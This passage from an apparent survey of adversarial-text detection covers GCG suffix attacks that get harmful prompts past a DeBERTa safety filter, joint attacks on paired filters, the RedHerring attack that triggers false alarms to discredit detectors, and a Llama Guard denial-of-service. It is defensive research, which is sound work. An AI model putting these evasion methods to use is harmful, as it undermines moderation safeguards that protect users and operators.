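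Nguyen-Son et al. and Dong et al. had used this idea against synonym substitution. Leong applied it to harmful prompts, comparing the attacked DeBERTa filter's score with a second model's and flagging a prompt if the difference exceeded a threshold that only 5% of clean inputs exceeded. After the GCG attacks, the filter scored 49 of the 100 prompts as harmless, including two it had scored that way before the attacks. The comparison flagged 37 of these 49 with Llama Guard 3 as the second model and 46 with Text-Moderation, another classifier.

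Nonsense alone usually doesn't cause the comparison to flag a prompt. When Leong added random suffixes of the same length, the comparison with Llama Guard flagged only 12.2% of the prompts. GCG had tuned its suffixes to DeBERTa, and they had much less effect on other models. In a related test, none of 50 suffixes that fooled DeBERTa changed Llama Guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Llama Guard therefore probably classified many of the missed prompts as harmless even without a suffix, in which case the attacker has to fool only DeBERTa.

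A detector that raised an alarm when either Llama Guard or Text-Moderation disagreed with DeBERTa caught 48 of the 49 prompts. But the two models' false alarms can add up, so if each flags 5% of clean inputs, the pair could flag up to 10%. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, caught 41 of the 49 prompts but did better on false alarms, classifying only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts as harmful.

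There is much less evidence about rewording. GPT-4o-mini gave the highest possible harmfulness score to the one reworded prompt that had fooled DeBERTa, but a single case provides almost no information about the detection rate. Two models trained on similar data might well misclassify the same story or indirect request. A fair test would need many reworded prompts that fool the first model and still achieve their purpose.

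An attacker who has access to both models can also try to fool them together. Leong tested this with GCG on 20 prompts, using two versions of one network saved at different points in its training. After the attack, both versions scored 11 of the prompts as harmless, but some prompts had scored as harmless before it. Of the 13 that both versions had originally scored as harmful, the attack succeeded on six, or 46%. These closely related versions may have been easier to fool together than two unrelated models would be.

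Trying to hide the disagreement can even hinder an attack. In another test, Leong had the attack lower the first model's score but penalised any gap between the two scores. If the second model's score stays high, the penalty pulls the first model's score back up towards it. With the penalty weight used in this test, lowering the first score further stops helping the attack once the scores are 0.25 apart. If the second score stays at 1, the first therefore stalls at 0.75, where the filter still blocks the prompt. The attack failed on 14 of 20 prompts, and nine of those ended with a first score of about 0.75. With another pair of versions, it failed on only three of ten.

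This obstacle comes from the attacker's choice of penalty. In further tests, the share of blocked prompts fell from 60% at the heaviest penalty to 25% at the lightest. An attacker who only needs to keep the gap below the alarm threshold has no reason to penalise gaps already below it.

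## False alarms, deliberate and accidental

An attacker can also try to discredit a detector by making it flag messages that the classifier has labelled correctly. Jonathan Rusert tested this in *RedHerring Attack*, published in September 2025. He attacked the detectors FGWS (which replaces rare words), WDR (which hides one word at a time) and UAPAD (which adds a fixed disturbance to a text's embeddings).

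### The three detectors on ordinary attacks

Rusert first tested how well the detectors catch synonym substitution. He attacked several classifiers with PWWS and gave each detector equal numbers of attacked and original texts. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three classifiers for each collection.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AG News | 93.2 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
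| IMDB | 84.5 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 64.3 | 82.7 | 79.7 |
| SST-2 | 72.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 |

On AG News, the individual results ranged from 88.7% to 94.1%. On Rotten Tomatoes, WDR reached only 55.5% with the ALBERT classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. The SST-2 averages are low partly because one of the three classifiers, a DistilBERT model, labelled only 55.7% of clean sentences correctly.

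The comparison favours UAPAD because Rusert chose the strength of the method's disturbance separately for each classifier and dataset to get the best detection. The chosen values ranged from 0.2 to 1.9, whereas Gao and colleagues had used 0.5 throughout. A defender would need attacked texts to tune the strength this way, which removes much of the appeal of a method designed to work without data.

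### Making the detector fire on purpose

Rusert imagines a company whose website rejects posts its classifier labels harmful and runs the detector on the rest. A moderator reads every post the detector flags. A text altered by the RedHerring attack has to trigger the detector, leave the classifier's label correct, and keep its meaning for a reader. The moderator therefore sees an acceptable post with the right label and no apparent reason for the alarm. If this happens often, moderators lose time and stop trusting the detector. The company may then switch it off, and a spammer can go back to altering posts to fool the classifier.

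The attack program adds words that a language model rates as plausible in context, and looks for additions that trigger the detector while the classifier's prediction stays correct. In one film review, it changed "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh". The next table gives the percentage of texts that each detector flagged before and after the attack, again averaged over three classifiers.

| Texts | WDR, before | WDR, after | FGWS, before | FGWS, after | UAPAD, before | UAPAD, after |
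|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AG News | 13.0 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 65.1 | 12.7 | 58.0 |
| IMDB | 13.8 | 34.2 | 10.8 | 82.0 | 23.2 | 43.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34.0 | 87.5 | 16.1 | 86.2 | 24.9 | 73.9 |
| SST-2 | 37.1 | 91.6 | 25.5 | 85.2 | 32.8 | 74.1 |

Detection accuracy therefore fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points for WDR, 62.3 for FGWS and 39.0 for UAPAD. Classifier accuracy rose by 3.0, 7.8 and 7.7 points respectively, because the program rejects words that mislead the classifier but accepts words that help it. Without the weak DistilBERT model, the last two gains are both a little under 6 points.

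WDR and UAPAD were much easier to trigger on short texts, where one added word is a larger share of the message. FGWS was easy to trigger on long reviews too. Rusert suggests that FGWS is vulnerable because it doesn't change common words, but this would explain a missed attack better than a false alarm. A more likely cause is the threshold he used, which flags a text if the classifier's confidence falls by just five percentage points.

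Having to keep the classifier correct barely limits how much an attacker can damage a detector. When Rusert dropped this requirement on AG News and Rotten Tomatoes, the average damage to each detector changed by no more than about four points.

The attack needs access that an outsider may not have. Rusert assumes the attacker can send unlimited texts to both the classifier and the detector and see their labels and confidence scores. Few websites would show a poster the detector's score. An attacker could build a private copy, since the methods are public, but Rusert did not test whether texts made against one copy also trigger another.

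### Is it a false alarm?

Three people judged 40 RedHerring texts, 40 texts altered by PWWS and 40 unaltered ones. They saw the classifier's and detector's labels and decided whether someone had changed each text to fool the classifier. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the PWWS texts and 87% of the unaltered ones. Agreement among the three was only fair, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This supports Rusert's claim that the attack sets people against the detector, but single judgments by paid annotators cannot show how a moderator's trust changes over weeks of false alarms.

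The altered texts scored about 90 to 98 out of 100 on BERTScore, an automatic similarity measure, in three collections and about 80 in SST-2. Some additions still change the emphasis, as when "somewhat flawed" became "somewhat heavily flawed".

Someone has tampered with a RedHerring text, so whether flagging it is a false alarm depends on what the detector is for. Gao and colleagues counted failed attacks as adversarial in their harder test, and by that standard the flag is correct. A moderator who only wants to find mislabelled posts would still consider it a waste of time.

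Shill and Nandi tested how often detectors of AI-written text flag altered human writing. They set each detector's threshold on clean human documents, then applied the same 11 attacks to human and machine-written documents and counted the human ones wrongly flagged as machine-written. Defenders of other filters could copy this design, since the false positive rate on unaltered messages does not predict the rate on harmless messages that someone has altered.

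False alarms can also deny people a service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) considers an attacker who can insert text into the template that another user's software adds to each prompt. About 30 characters of innocuous-looking text made the filter Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of safe requests. This attack causes the filter to misclassify requests, whereas RedHerring causes a false alarm in the detector while the classifier's prediction stays correct.

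### Two attempts at a defence

Rusert proposes a confidence check that dismisses the detector's flag if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a limit C. Rusert reasons that an evasion attack usually leaves the classifier with low confidence, while RedHerring does not.

In a test on AG News with C at about 0.9, the check reduced the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS flagged from 65.1% to 17.4%. It also reduced the share of PWWS attacks that FGWS caught, from 96.8% to 88.9%. WDR showed a similar but slightly smaller improvement.

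The check's weakness is that it dismisses every flag on a text that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence, so an attacker who causes such a mistake doesn't have to fool the detector. PWWS rarely made the classifier that confident in the VoteTRANS experiments, but a reworded message may do so more easily. The check may also help less on short texts, since the system would still flag two of Rusert's five sample reviews, on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.9.

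Retraining the detector helped much less. Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring texts from Rotten Tomatoes and ran the attack again. Accuracy on the altered texts rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa and from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT.

Retraining can also create false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector that protects web-browsing AI agents from malicious pop-ups. Training it on the attack pages cut the compromise rate from 91.5% to zero for one agent and from 87.0% to zero for another. But false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7% when legitimate notices replaced the malicious pop-ups. The retrained detector also flagged over 40% of harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, where the original detector had flagged none. It had probably learned to treat any pop-up as an attack.

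### When attacks are rare

Most false alarms need no attacker. Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, but in ordinary traffic attacks may be very rare. If a share π of messages is adversarial, and the detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Take FGWS on IMDb reviews attacked by PWWS, where Mozes and colleagues measured t = 76.4% and f = 9.3%. For 100,000 messages, the results would be:

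| Adversarial messages | Caught | Clean messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 38,200 | 4,650 | 89.1% |
| 10,000 | 7,640 | 8,370 | 47.7% |
| 1,000 | 764 | 9,207 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 76 | 9,291 | 0.8% |

With 100 attacks, the detector flags about 122 clean messages for every attack it catches. A stricter threshold helps only somewhat. At a false positive rate of 1%, FGWS caught about a third of the hardest attacks on IMDb. At those rates, the detector would catch 34 attacks and flag 999 clean messages. For half of the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.08%.

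Few experiments are large enough to measure such a low rate. In the web-agent benchmark, most detectors raised no alarm in 60 runs on ordinary pages, but a detector with a false positive rate of nearly 5% would do the same one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.08%, a defender would need about 3,900 clean messages without an alarm.

Published false positive rates are also not always calculated the same way. Dong and colleagues report rates of 21% and 26%, but they divide the false alarms by the number of flagged texts rather than the number of clean texts. Their figures therefore depend on how many attacks the test set contained, and would be much higher where attacks are rare.

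### Why clean messages trigger the test

Some legitimate messages are ambiguous and lie close to the decision boundary, as many attacked ones do. If a transformation moves such a message's spam probability from 0.45 to 0.52, a test that compares labels will flag it as adversarial.

The classifier also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. It may misread a sarcastic review because of a few misleading words, and a transformation that replaces those words can restore the right label, as it can after an attack. When attacks are rare, these natural errors greatly outnumber them. RoBERTa mislabelled 6.6% of clean IMDb reviews in the FGWS experiments, which would be about 6,600 errors in 100,000 messages. If there were also about 100 attacks, and all of them fooled the classifier, even a perfect detector of classifier errors would find only about 1.5 attacks per 100 flags.

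Rusert's results suggest that false alarms are more common when the classifier is poor. FGWS flagged 51.3% of unaltered SST-2 sentences with the weak DistilBERT model and 8.9% with RoBERTa, which labelled 94.0% of the sentences correctly. Other factors also matter. ALBERT was almost as accurate as RoBERTa, at 92.7%, yet UAPAD flagged 43.0% of the sentences with ALBERT and 15.8% with RoBERTa.

### The cost of checking every message

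A detector has to process all 100,000 messages to find the 100 attacks. The next table compares the number of classifier runs per message, including the run on the original text.

| Method | Runs per message | 43-word news item | 215-word review |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FGWS | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UAPAD | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPS | K + 1, plus a gradient calculation | 21 | 21 |
| RS&V | k + 1 | 26 | 26 |
| WDR | One per word, plus the original | 44 | 216 |
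| RanMASK certificate | One per sampled copy | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The GPS figures use K = 20, Tuck and Verma's main setting. With K = 5, which works almost as well, GPS needs only six runs.

A detector's running time depends on more than the number of classifier runs. In Gao and colleagues' timing test on SST-2, FGWS took 22% longer than ordinary classification, while UAPAD took only 5% longer because the graphics processor handled both of its runs in parallel. On a server already at full capacity, the second run would probably take about as long as the first. Density estimation needs only one classifier run per text, but it took about 22 times as long as ordinary classification in the same test.

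A defender can save computation by checking in stages. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) describes a smoothed classifier that first labels a small number of random copies of the input. If a statistical test finds a clear enough majority, the classifier returns that label. Otherwise, it runs on more copies. The method assumes that adversarial texts are less likely than clean ones to produce a clear majority.

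A second, different detector can also check only the messages that the first one flags. FGWS needs 200,000 classifier runs to check all 100,000 messages, and sending its roughly 9,400 flags to RS&V adds about 234,000. Running RS&V on everything would take 2.6 million. If RS&V confirmed 90% of the real attacks and 10% of the false alarms, 69 attacks and 929 clean messages would remain flagged, so about 7% of the remaining flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because both detectors tend to flag the same borderline messages.

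### What an operator can do with a flag

At a precision of 0.8%, blocking every flagged message would punish far more honest writers than attackers. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per message, reviewing 9,367 flags by hand takes about 78 hours, or roughly an hour for each attack found. An attacker with a working RedHerring program can add to this workload by posting more harmless texts.

Precision matters less when the system replaces the label automatically. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on clean text barely changed when RS&V returned its voted label for flagged texts. Some flagged clean texts were already misclassified, and the vote can correct those errors. Dong and colleagues' repair step also eliminates some false alarms without human review.

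A flag is still some evidence of an attack, since it raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.8%. An operator can record each flag and act only when the same sender has several. If messages were flagged independently, an honest sender with a false-alarm rate of 9.3% would have six or more of ten messages flagged about once in 10,000 cases. A sender who attacks with every message, at a detection rate of 76.4%, would have that many flagged 94% of the time. Counting flags by sender would also expose an account that repeatedly posts RedHerring texts.

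However, it is optimistic to assume that false alarms are independent. Someone who writes in dialect or uses many technical terms may trigger FGWS repeatedly, so an operator should look at the messages before restricting the account. An attacker can also spread messages over many accounts to keep the number of alarms per account low.
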